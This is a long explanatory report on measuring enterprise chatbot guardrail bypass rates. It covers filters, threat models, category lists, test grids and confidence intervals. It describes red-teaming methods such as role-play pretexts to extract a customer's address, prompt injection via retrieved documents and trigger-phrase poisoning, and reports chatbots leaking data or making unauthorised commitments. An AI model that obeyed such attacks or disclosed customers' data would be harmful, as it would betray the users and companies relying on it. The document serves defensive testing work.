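# Estimating how often attacks get past an enterprise chatbot's guardrails, category by category

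## What guardrails, bypasses and risk profiles are

An enterprise chatbot is a program that answers questions from customers or staff on a company's behalf, in ordinary language. Older chatbots match each question to a prewritten answer. Newer ones pass the question to a large language model (LLM), which composes a new reply each time, so the company cannot read the replies before launch. Companies therefore put guardrails around the model. A guardrail is any control that checks or limits what a chatbot receives or says, such as a filter on incoming messages or outgoing replies, or a rule in the chatbot's standing instructions. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) uses the word in a similarly broad way, for templates and validation rules as well as filters.

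Chatbots go wrong in public fairly often. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the US research organisation MITRE, collects 52 incidents in which a chatbot or similar system produced text that caused or could have caused harm. In one, a user got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. In another, the parcel firm DPD disabled part of its chatbot after it swore and criticised the company. A company that runs a chatbot needs to know how often attacks get past its guardrails, for which kinds of harm, and which guardrail to change first.

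### The path of one message

Suppose an online retailer runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders. A user who falsely claims to work in the retailer's warehouse asks it for the delivery address on a stranger's order. The retailer prohibits the chatbot from disclosing that address.

An input filter reads the message before the model does. Simple filters look for listed keywords. Others are classifiers, small models that score how harmful a text looks and block whatever scores above a threshold. A company can also use a general-purpose LLM as the filter. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes guardrails in which an ordinary model follows written instructions on how to read a safety policy and answer "block" or "allow". If the filter flags the warehouse story, the attack stops at this stage.

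If the filter lets the user's question through, the chatbot's software assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions and might include a rule against discussing other people's orders. It then adds documents found by searching the company's data, a step known as retrieval, followed by the user's question. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) shows a template of this sort from a chatbot that explained a university's regulations, with the instructions, retrieved passages and question in a single prompt. The rule about other people's orders is thus more text for the model to take into account, and the model may fail to follow it.

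Limiting which records the search can reach gives the retailer a firmer defence. If the search cannot reach other customers' records, the model has no address to reveal, however convincing the attacker's story. A search with wider access may retrieve exactly the record the attacker wants. The retrieved documents are also a possible risk, because a filter that checks only the user's message does not screen them.

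The model may still refuse, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests, a process they call alignment. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a 2025 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes alignment from guardrails because a company can change a guardrail without changing the model. Refusals are also somewhat inconsistent. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a message on one try and answer the same message on the next.

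Last, an output filter checks the draft reply. A filter for personal data could detect the address and block the reply or blank out the line. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, uses this as the final check before a reply reaches the user, because it can stop a prohibited reply even when the attack has worked on the model. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, puts both filters in one program between the user and the model. When an answer fails a check, the program can have the model repair it and then check it again, or send a prewritten message instead.

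If the output filter doesn't flag the response, the stranger's address appears on the attacker's screen. This attack is a bypass because it gets past every guardrail and produces the prohibited outcome. If a message gets past the input filter but the chatbot refuses it, the attack has failed.

### Miss rates and bypass rates

To measure any of this, a tester sends the chatbot attacks and counts how many succeed. The tester first defines a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what goals, access and number of attempts they have, and decides what counts as success. For the retailer, the attacker might be a member of the public with no account who sends up to 20 messages to get another customer's address, and the attack succeeds if a reply contains a real one.

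The tester also needs a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A judge's verdict can conflict with the company's policy. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of a refund chatbot that responds to a message about self-harm. A general safety classifier would pass a kind and safe reply, but the reply would be a failure if the company wanted the chatbot to decline the subject altogether because of liability.

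Testers and vendors report several different rates, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of attacks that one filter, tested alone, fails to flag | The input filter passes 10 of 100 attack messages: 10% |
| False-block rate | Share of legitimate messages that a filter blocks | The filter stops 3 of 1,000 ordinary delivery questions: 0.3% |
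| Bypass rate | True probability that an attack of a stated kind ends in a bypass | In the very long run, 2 in 100 requests with the warehouse story would yield an address |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacks in a test that the judge counts as successful; an estimate of a bypass rate | The judge counts 5 successes in 200 test attacks: 2.5% |
| One-shot rate | Probability that a single attempt succeeds | 2% for one message |
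| Any-of-K rate | Probability that at least one of K attempts at the same goal succeeds | About 33% for 20 messages, if each has an independent 2% chance |

The last two rows can describe the same chatbot at the same time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, that mixed the two. One attack method scored 89%, counting a goal as met if any of 392 responses succeeded. Its rival scored 31% with one response per goal. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores could not show which method was better.

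The gap between miss rate and bypass rate matters most to a company choosing filters, because vendors can test a filter by itself but the company has to run the whole chatbot. Unit 42's results give a sense of the gap, though its parent company sells products in this market. Before 10 March 2025, the team took 123 attack prompts that human raters had already seen succeed elsewhere and ran them against the filters of three cloud platforms at their strictest settings, with the same underlying model each time. The input filters blocked 65, 112 and 114 of the prompts, so their miss rates were 47%, 9% and 7%.

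Those figures overstate how often an attacker would have succeeded, because the model refused many of the prompts that the filters missed. In a separate run with the input filters off, the output filters stopped only two, one and none of the 123. An output filter has nothing to stop when the model refuses, so a low count can mean either that the model refused most of the prompts or that the filter missed harmful replies. Unit 42 did find cases in which the model complied and the output filter let the harmful reply through. Those cases are the bypasses, and neither count of blocked messages gives their rate.

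The difference between the miss rate and the bypass rate affects what to fix. Suppose 100 attacks arrive and the retailer's input filter misses 10. The model refuses seven of those, the output filter catches one of the remaining three, and two get through. The miss rate is 10% and the bypass rate is 2%. The retailer then buys a better input filter that misses only five. If the model would have refused the five extra messages that the new filter catches, two attacks still get through, so the bypass rate stays at 2% even though the miss rate has halved.

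Multiplying the miss rates of filters tested separately doesn't give the bypass rate either, because attacks that get past one filter are not typical and may be of a kind that the next filter also handles badly. Stanley and Lettie borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which every safeguard is a slice with holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. The holes presumably line up more often when the slices are alike. *Persona Guardrail*, for instance, uses one classifier model to check both input and output, which simplifies maintenance but could leave both checks weak on the same subjects.

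### What a deployer can change

The company that deploys a chatbot rarely controls the model, which it usually rents from a developer. It does control much of what surrounds the model: the filters and their thresholds, the system prompt, the data the chatbot can search and the subjects it handles. To limit the subjects the LLM handles, Stanley and Lettie suggest answering certain high-stakes questions with replies that staff have approved in advance, rather than letting the LLM write them.

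Some filters have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* points out that when an LLM acts as the filter and gives only a verdict, only its instructions can be adjusted. Where a filter has a sensitivity setting, the label can be misleading. Unit 42 notes that "low" commonly means low tolerance for risk, and therefore the strictest filtering.

Stricter filters can block more harmless prompts. On 1,000 harmless prompts, the three platforms' input filters had false-block rates of 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1%. The platform with the highest rate also caught the most attacks, but only two more than the platform at 0.6%. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions, which might matter little to a retailer but would matter to a company that offers homework help.

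All these settings affect the result, so a safety score that a developer publishes for the bare model does not apply to the finished chatbot. Goh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding retrieval or slightly changing the system prompt made a model less safe.

### Techniques and categories

An attack technique is the way an attacker tries to bring about a prohibited outcome. A vulnerability category is a class of prohibited outcome that the company tests and reports separately. In the warehouse story, the technique is role-play and the category is disclosure of customer data. An attacker could use the same story to get a staff discount, which belongs in another category, or use a different technique to get the same customer address.

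Writers often don't distinguish between an attack technique and the harm it causes. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection (input that an attacker writes to override a chatbot's instructions) among the vulnerabilities of LLM applications. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues treat it as a means of attack, and see the risk as the resulting harm to the organisation, its users or third parties. Their view is more useful to a deployer, because a 4% bypass rate for prompt injection doesn't show whether the company could lose customer records or suffer an embarrassing screenshot. Engineers still need to know the technique, since it suggests which guardrail to repair, so a good test log records both the technique and the harm.

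Some failures involve no attack technique. Air Canada had to pay a passenger who had simply asked its chatbot a question and been misinformed about the refund policy. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues weight unprovoked failures most heavily because, in their view, the user shares none of the responsibility. The bypass rate counts only attacks, so a company has to look for unprovoked failures separately.

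### Frequency, bypass rate and harm

The expected harm in a category over a year depends on how often people attack it, how often their attacks get through and how much harm each success causes. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard for analysing information risk, breaks risk down in the same way. It calls a hacker's attack on a web server a threat event, which becomes a loss event only if the attack succeeds. The standard calls the probability of this "vulnerability", a different use of the word from that in "vulnerability category". The probability applies only to a particular kind of attack, which the standard illustrates with a rope whose strength is no help against fire.

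Tests measure only how often attacks get through. The tester decides how many attacks to send, so the total doesn't indicate how many real attackers to expect, and leaking an invented address in a test causes no loss to measure. The company has to estimate the frequency of attacks from its own logs or from experience elsewhere, and the cost of a leak by asking people who know what a leaked record means in legal fees, staff time and lost customers.

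The frequency and the rate must also count the same thing. If the logs count single messages, the company should use the one-shot rate. If they count determined people who each try 20 times, it needs the any-of-20 rate, because the one-shot rate would badly understate the harm. *Fixing NIST 800-30*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes the Open Group's method, adds the useful check that a loss cannot be more likely than the attack that causes it. It criticizes a table in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where some combinations of "low" and "moderate" ratings break that rule.

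A risk profile is a table that lists the estimated bypass rate, attack frequency and harm for each category, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The retailer's row for customer data might record that about 2 attacks in 100 get through, with a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation in the test) from under 1 to 5. It might also record a few dozen logged attempts a month, probably an undercount, and that each successful attack means notifying a customer and perhaps a regulator. Scanners, programs that send a chatbot large sets of prepared attacks, can help to estimate the bypass rate. According to a 2025 NIST report, organisations keep such records because written estimates of likelihood and impact let managers prioritise their responses and explain them to others. The estimates go out of date, and this may happen quickly for a chatbot because its model, documents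 and attackers can all change.

A single score for the whole chatbot would hide most of the differences between attack categories, though it would be easier to read than a table. If a tester made 900 attempts to get the retailer's chatbot to swear and 100 attempts to extract customer data, and the chatbot never swore but gave up data 30 times, its overall score would be 97% safe. With 500 attempts of each kind, the same chatbot with the same settings would score about 85%.

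Goh and colleagues therefore recommend splitting scores by category, and they decline to name a general threshold for "safe enough". In their example, a maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful language and a great deal about wrong technical answers, while the operator of a companion chatbot has the opposite priorities. They also warn that a perfect score covers only the attacks that someone thought to try, and that a chatbot with a poor score may still be fit to launch if, say, users must log in before they can reach it.

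## Choosing the vulnerability categories to test

A risk profile has a row for each vulnerability category, so a company has to choose its categories before it can estimate how often attacks succeed. Several organisations publish lists that could be a starting point, but they disagree about what counts as a category. A company that adopts one of these lists unchanged will probably test for things it permits and miss things it prohibits.

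### Four published lists

OWASP writes its Top 10 for LLM Applications for developers and security staff. The 2026 edition has the following entries, in order, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a trade-press article that OWASP helped to produce:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency: a model has more permissions or autonomy than its job requires
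4. Supply chain risks: someone tampers with models, data or components from outside suppliers
5. Data and model poisoning: someone corrupts the data a model learns from, or the model itself
6. Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use disrupts the service or runs up its costs
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure: the chatbot reveals its system prompt or other text meant only for the model
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the search technology behind retrieval
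10. Improper output handling: other software acts on the model's replies without checking them

Most of these are weaknesses in an application. Only a few, such as disclosure and misinformation, come close to being prohibited outcomes.

The order doesn't show which attacks succeed most often. OWASP (2026) relied on expert judgement and tested it against thousands of real incidents. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams fight prompt injection hard. That may be right, but the count could also be low because the attack rarely works. A company can't get a bypass rate from either the rank or the count.

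Stanley and Lettie, in their report for MITRE, drew their categories from reported incidents instead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for "chatbot" or "LLM", narrowed 135 results to 52 incidents, and sorted those into ten categories. Seven concern what a chatbot says: false information, commitments the company didn't intend, information that helps someone do harm, bad advice, leaks, toxic content and biased recommendations. The other three concern chatbots that act like people, for example by forming emotional bonds with users. The list may underrepresent data theft that goes unnoticed. News reports probably overrepresent failures that users can screenshot, and Stanley and Lettie excluded incidents that involved only breaches of account security.

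NIST's Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, is broader. Stanley and Lettie compared its 12 risks with their own MITRE categories and found no match for three: environmental impacts, intellectual property and problems with suppliers' components. The NIST list has no entry for unintended commitments, such as a chatbot agreeing to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar. It also groups dangerous guidance with hateful content, which MITRE separates, and splits MITRE's single category for leaks into personal data and company secrets.

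*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a filter from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that uses the categories of S-Eval, a published safety benchmark. S-Eval's 28 categories, arranged in nine groups, are kinds of content that the filter can look for in a text, such as drug crimes, cyberbullying and unqualified legal advice. None obviously covers a chatbot that promises an unauthorised refund, because the words of the promise are harmless in themselves.

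If the retailer's chatbot leaked a customer's address, the leak would have a place on all four lists:

| List | What an entry is | Where the leaked address belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Usually a weakness in the application | Sensitive information disclosure, and perhaps also prompt injection or vector and embedding weaknesses, depending on how the attacker got it |
| MITRE (2024) | A way in which chatbots have failed | Leakage of personal data |
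| NIST profile (2024) | A risk that generative AI creates or worsens | Data privacy |
| S-Eval, in Alibaba's filter | A kind of content in a text | Personal privacy, which also covers the attempt to get the address |

### Why the rates don't combine

Suppose one tool reports a 6% success rate for prompt injection and another reports 2% for disclosure of personal data. The average, 4%, would not be the success rate for either category, and if attackers used prompt injection to get the data, some bypasses would count towards both figures. A figure for S-Eval's personal privacy category might instead measure how well a filter detects requests for personal details, because the category includes attempts to obtain them. The filter is correct to flag such a request whether or not the chatbot would have disclosed the details.

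Two datasets can also be labelled differently under what is nominally the same standard. Alibaba's team pooled training examples from many public sources and relabelled them all according to S-Eval. Some examples switched from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. The team removed some of these, about 10% of the data, so the filter would learn a more consistent standard.

Even rates from a single list are hard to compare across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test writers rarely match the difficulty of their prompts, so a chatbot that does worse on hate than on adult content may simply have been given harder prompts on hate. They think the comparison makes sense when the prompts in each category reflect what users of the deployed chatbot actually send. The rates then measure how often the chatbot fails in real use, but not how vulnerable it is in an absolute sense.

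### Weaknesses that a black-box test cannot see

In a black-box test, the tester sends messages and reads replies but can't see the software behind them. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues excluded the entries in an earlier OWASP list that this kind of test can't directly identify: poisoned training data, supply chain weaknesses and badly designed plug-ins. A poisoned model may produce odd replies, but the tester would not know that poisoning was the cause. The model may also behave normally throughout the test, for example if it was poisoned to misbehave only when a message contains a certain phrase and no test message includes that phrase.

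Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues also set aside improper output handling, because the damage happens after the reply leaves the chatbot. If the retailer's software copies replies into its order database, a tester who sees only the chat can't tell whether anything checks them first.

They excluded excessive agency because a standalone chatbot only answers questions and has few permissions to abuse. Fewer chatbots are that limited now. OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in 2026, and a retailer may well let its chatbot issue refunds. A tester can partly check for excessive agency from outside by requesting a refund that a test account isn't due and then checking the account's balance.

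The company needs other evidence for the hidden weaknesses, such as suppliers' records of where a model and its data came from, or a review of which documents the search can reach. The search deserves particular attention if one system holds several customers' data, because SC Media notes that attackers may then be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when login controls are in place. The risk profile should list any weakness that nobody has checked as untested, since a zero would suggest that someone had looked and found nothing.

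### Building a company's own list

*Measuring What Matters*, a framework by Goh and colleagues, explains how an organisation can turn general lists of risks into its own. It starts with a long list of possible risks and suggests drawing them from sources such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, and from laws and standards. Some laws and standards may bind the organisation, as the EU AI Act does where it applies, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary.

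The organisation then works out how each risk would show up in its own chatbot, including when people use it for unintended purposes, and decides whether it can accept the result. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff review the list, since each group is likely to notice problems the others miss.

Much of the remaining work is cutting down the list of categories. Goh and colleagues drop abstract concerns such as existential risk, which give a tester little to act on, and keep concrete ones such as unqualified medical advice. They also drop distinctions that wouldn't change what the organisation does. If the retailer would protect addresses and phone numbers with the same filter and search limits, it needs only one category for both. They use legal definitions where these exist. Their hateful content category, for example, follows the characteristics listed in Singapore's Workplace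 Fairness Act, such as age, nationality and sex.

The Singapore agency ended up with 12 categories in three groups:

- **Undesirable content:** hateful text, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and all other misconduct.
- **Specialised advice:** legal, financial and medical advice, which users may act on because a government chatbot seems authoritative.
- **Political content:** domestic politics, geopolitics and policies on race or religion, where the public expects civil servants to be neutral.

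Four of the categories have two levels of severity. Within hateful content, for example, a derogatory stereotype is less severe than a call for violence, so the agency could issue a warning for the first and a ban for the second. The agency also leaves out tests that don't suit a particular chatbot. For example, it doesn't run the medical tests on a biology tutor, because the tutor is supposed to discuss medical subjects.

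A retailer would do better to copy the method than the list. None of the 12 categories covers leaks of personal data or unintended commitments, which are probably two of the retailer's largest risks. Following the advice to merge categories that call for the same response could also hide differences in harm in a risk profile. The same search limits might prevent the leak of one address and the leak of the whole customer list, but the second leak would do far more harm. Severity levels would let the retailer distinguish the two without adding a category.

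### Checking prompts against the policy

Even a well-chosen category can produce a meaningless rate if its prompts ask for nothing the company prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of attack methods. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

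The models in that comparison, which are now old, had baseline ASRs of 31% to 52% even though nobody used an attack technique, and the rates reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many that no reasonable interpretation of the policies would prohibit. The adult content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

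They then checked each of the ten political prompts against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their study. That version prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, seven prompts were borderline and two were harmless.

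Many of the ten political activities prompts ask whether a model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a candidate or an audience. A natural reply is to say yes and ask for details, which produces no campaign material. Only one prompt clearly broke the rules, by asking how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. In the reviewed replies, Meta's Llama 3 refused that prompt and gave some kind of answer to the other nine. A judge that counted every answer as a successful attack would give Llama 3 an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% in this category, even though the model refused the only clear violation.

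The borderline verdicts depend heavily on wording. For example, OpenAI's policy also prohibited "facilitating" political campaigning, and it is unclear whether vague advice on how to lobby counts. Another reader might well classify some of the seven differently. A different policy could change the verdicts altogether. The Singapore agency wants its chatbots to stay out of domestic politics, so one that answered questions about running a campaign there would arguably have failed. The same 90% might therefore alarm that agency but hardly matter to a company with no rule about politics.

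Before a test, someone who knows the company's policy should read the prompts, or a random sample if there are thousands, and check whether an answer that fully complied with the prompt would break a rule. If the harmless prompts resemble what customers ask, the tester can use them to measure the false-block rate.

### From a written rule to test goals

Suppose the retailer has this rule: "The chatbot may give a customer's personal details only to that customer, and only after they have logged in." The category is disclosure of customer data. The tester still needs a success criterion, which states exactly which replies count as the prohibited outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to an expert's ruling on whether a reply violates the policy. An exact criterion can still be a bad one, as they show with a deliberately silly example that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the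 word "hibiscus".

The retailer's criterion could be that an attack succeeds if a reply reveals or confirms at least one personal detail of a customer who is not the logged-in user. For an attacker with no account, that means any customer. The wording settles several awkward cases in advance:

- If the attacker guesses a phone number and the chatbot says it is correct, the attack succeeds.
- If the chatbot merely repeats an address that the attacker typed, without confirming it, the attack fails.
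- If the chatbot invents an address, the attack also fails, because no customer's data has leaked. The retailer might record the reply as false information.

The tester can put fictional customers in a test copy of the database and check the chatbot's replies against those customers' records to tell a leaked address from an invented one. This also avoids exposing real people.

The tester can then write test goals, which describe what an attacker wants without yet choosing a technique. For this category they might include:

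- getting the delivery address for someone else's order;
- finding out what a named customer has bought;
- confirming a guess at another customer's phone number;
- getting the names of all customers in a particular town.

Testers then write one or more prompts for each goal. Goh and colleagues recommend aiming each prompt at a single risk, so that a failure clearly belongs to one category. If a prompt touches on several risks, they count it only in the most relevant category, because counting it in each would distort the scores. They also phrase prompts variously as questions, statements and instructions, and write some in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, because a model may handle its real users' language less well than standard English.

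### The grid and its cost

Crossing the categories with attack techniques gives a grid. Each cell holds the attempts to reach one category's goals by one technique. Prompt injection, as a technique, goes in a column, while disclosure of customer data goes in a row. The retailer's plan might look like this, with the number of attempts in each cell:

| Category | Plain request | Role-play | Disguised wording | Instructions hidden in a retrieved document |
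|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disclosure of customer data | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Unauthorised refunds or discounts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Abusive language | 50 | 50 | 50 | Untested |
| Unqualified legal advice | 50 | 50 | Untested | Untested |

This plan needs 1,450 attempts. If a person spends a minute judging each reply, the judging takes about 24 hours. Making 200 attempts in each of the 16 cells would produce 3,200 replies, which would take more than 53 hours to judge. Each new technique adds a cell to every row, and repeating the grid in a second language doubles the number of cells.

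The Singapore agency's test set shows how quickly the number of prompts grows. It began with 1,600 basic prompts, and combining them with attack templates produced another 33,600, or 21 for each basic prompt. A person who took a minute per reply would need 560 hours to judge one reply to every templated prompt.

If the total number of attempts is fixed, more cells mean fewer attempts in each. Spread evenly, 1,600 attempts give 100 per cell in a grid of 16 and 25 per cell in a grid of 64. With 25 attempts, a single success moves the measured rate by four percentage points. A retailer that can't run enough attempts to fill many columns could use the three levels of difficulty that Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues use: failures that nobody provoked, simple requests for something prohibited, and advanced techniques such as prompt injection. It would have to exclude the unprovoked failures from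 the bypass rate.

The cells needn't contain equal numbers of prompts, either. Goh and colleagues allow the number to vary with how common or severe a risk is, provided the imbalance isn't extreme, and they advise starting small and expanding. It is sensible to start with the column of plain requests. If the chatbot gives a stranger's address to anyone who asks, the retailer can fix that before it pays for 600 more elaborate attempts in the same row.

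## The statistics of a bypass rate

After a test, each cell of the retailer's grid holds a count, such as 3 successes in 50 attempts, which is an ASR of 6%. But the retailer wants to know how often attacks will succeed once the public can send them. How well the ASR predicts this depends on what the tester meant to measure, how many attacks they sent, and how similar those attacks were to each other and to the ones real people will try.

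### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASRs to survival rates in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those rates describe the people in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about future patients, for whom the rates are only estimates. An ASR is likewise an estimate of a probability that nobody can observe directly.

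A bypass rate is the probability that a chatbot's reply meets a success criterion when an attacker works under given conditions towards a goal picked at random from a distribution of attack goals. The tester has to specify the criterion, the distribution and the conditions. The distribution describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover the attacker's access, information, resources and method.

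In practice, a test substitutes a judge for the success criterion, a finite list of prompts for the goal distribution, and a test account with certain permissions for the attacker's conditions. The ASR is a good estimate only if these substitutes closely match what they replace.

The bypass rate depends on the goal distribution, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the retailer's chatbot reveals a single address in 1% of attacks that ask for one, and a list of all the customers in a town in 11% of attacks that ask for that. If four attackers in five want a single address and the rest want the list, the bypass rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. If half want the list, the rate is 6%, even though the chatbot and its guardrails are the same. A tester who writes equal numbers of prompts for the two goals will get an ASR near 6% whatever real attackers want. Recording the results for each goal separately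 lets the retailer reweight them if its logs show a different mix.

The number of attempts is also part of the definition, since a one-shot rate and an any-of-20 rate are different probabilities.

### Comparing two ASRs

Suppose the retailer measured an ASR of 8% in March, changed a filter, and measured 4% in June. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for drawing a conclusion from such a difference. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two ASRs estimate probabilities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately measure the probability it is meant to estimate.

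Conceptual coherence fails if the March attackers had 20 attempts per goal and the June attackers had one. In the medical trial, this would be like comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other. Differences in how testers choose their attacks cause a subtler failure. Some testers tune an attack on a set of prompts and report its success on those same prompts, while others report its success on new ones. Some try many attack templates and report only the best. They all call the result an ASR, and the figure generally rises with the number of options the attacker has.

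Measurement validity fails if the prompts don't ask for anything prohibited, as with the questions about dating apps in Chu and colleagues' prompt set. It also fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one version's replies than on the other's.

Repeating the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who includes a benchmark's questions in the training data for a new model. The questions haven't changed, but they no longer measure the same thing. The retailer could have this problem if its vendor trained the June filter on the public prompts that the retailer uses for testing. The ASR would fall even if new attacks worked as well as before.

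The two tests don't have to be identical either. To measure toxic speech in Canada, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts in English and French. Similarly, the retailer could write new prompts for June, as long as they test for the same goals and are about as hard to refuse as the earlier ones. However, there is no standard way to match difficulty.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples from well-cited studies, which shows that these mistakes happen in serious work but not how common they are. Either way, following their advice takes little effort, since it mostly consists of writing down what the test is supposed to measure before running it.

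### From a count to an interval

A perfectly designed test would still be subject to chance. The usual model is the binomial distribution, which assumes that each of *n* tests succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* successes is

P(*k* successes) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of *n*. If the true bypass rate is 6% and the tester makes 50 attempts, exactly three succeed about 23% of the time. None succeed about 5% of the time, and six or more succeed about 8% of the time. The same chatbot could therefore score 0% one week and 12% the next without any change to it.

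This model can apply even when some goals are much easier than others. If the tester picks each goal at random, every test has the same chance of success before the pick.

A confidence interval turns the count into a range of plausible rates. The textbook version relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. It is the ASR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / *n*). For 3 successes in 50, that gives −0.6% to 12.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. For 0 successes in 50, it gives 0% to 0%, even though 50 failed attacks can't prove that the bypass rate is zero.

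Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and between 3 and 100 questions each. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it contained it less often.

Their simulation spread the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, which probably makes the textbook interval look more reliable than it is in security tests, where rates are often low. If the true bypass rate is 2% and the tester makes 100 attempts, there is a 13% chance that none will succeed. The interval then has no width and misses the true rate. Across repeated tests of this kind, the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

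Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed ASR. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true rate *p*, calculates the standard error that *p* would imply, and keeps *p* if the observed ASR lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The limits are

( *a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

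where *a* is the ASR and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 50, the interval runs from about 2.1% to 16.2%. At the upper end, a true rate of 16.2% would imply a standard error of about 5.2 points, so an observed 6% is just within 1.96 standard errors of it.

The interval is lopsided, with much more room above 6% than below. This is appropriate, because a rate can't fall below zero and a small test can easily miss attacks that would have worked. More attempts narrow it, but slowly:

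| Successes | Attempts | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 50 | 6% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| 12 | 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 30 | 500 | 6% | 4.2% to 8.4% |

The retailer's risk profile gave a bypass rate of about 2% for customer data, with an interval from under 1% to 5%. Four successful attacks in 200 attempts would produce those figures.

The 95% describes the method. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Strictly, only a Bayesian interval lets someone say there is a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true rate, and only if they accept its starting assumptions.

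When the retailer compares two configurations on the same prompts, it should compare the results prompt by prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls this a paired comparison. Prompts that get past one configuration tend to get past the other, so comparing results on each prompt removes some of the noise. Suppose 8 of 100 prompts succeeded before a filter change and 4 of the same 100 succeed after it. In the most favourable case, the change stopped four attacks and let no new ones through. If the change had made no difference, and each of those four results was equally likely to switch in either direction, all four would switch in the same direction one time in eight. Halving the ASR would therefore still be fairly weak evidence that the change helped.

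### When no attack succeeds

Companies often hope for a cell with no successes, and it is the result they are most likely to misread. The binomial model gives a simple upper limit. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* would make such a clean result very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

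(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 2.95% with 100 attempts and 0.99% with 300. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts, none successful | True rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
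| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate lies above the bound. This makes sense when the lower limit is zero. A two-sided 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 100 extends to 3.7%, so testers should say which kind of bound they are quoting.

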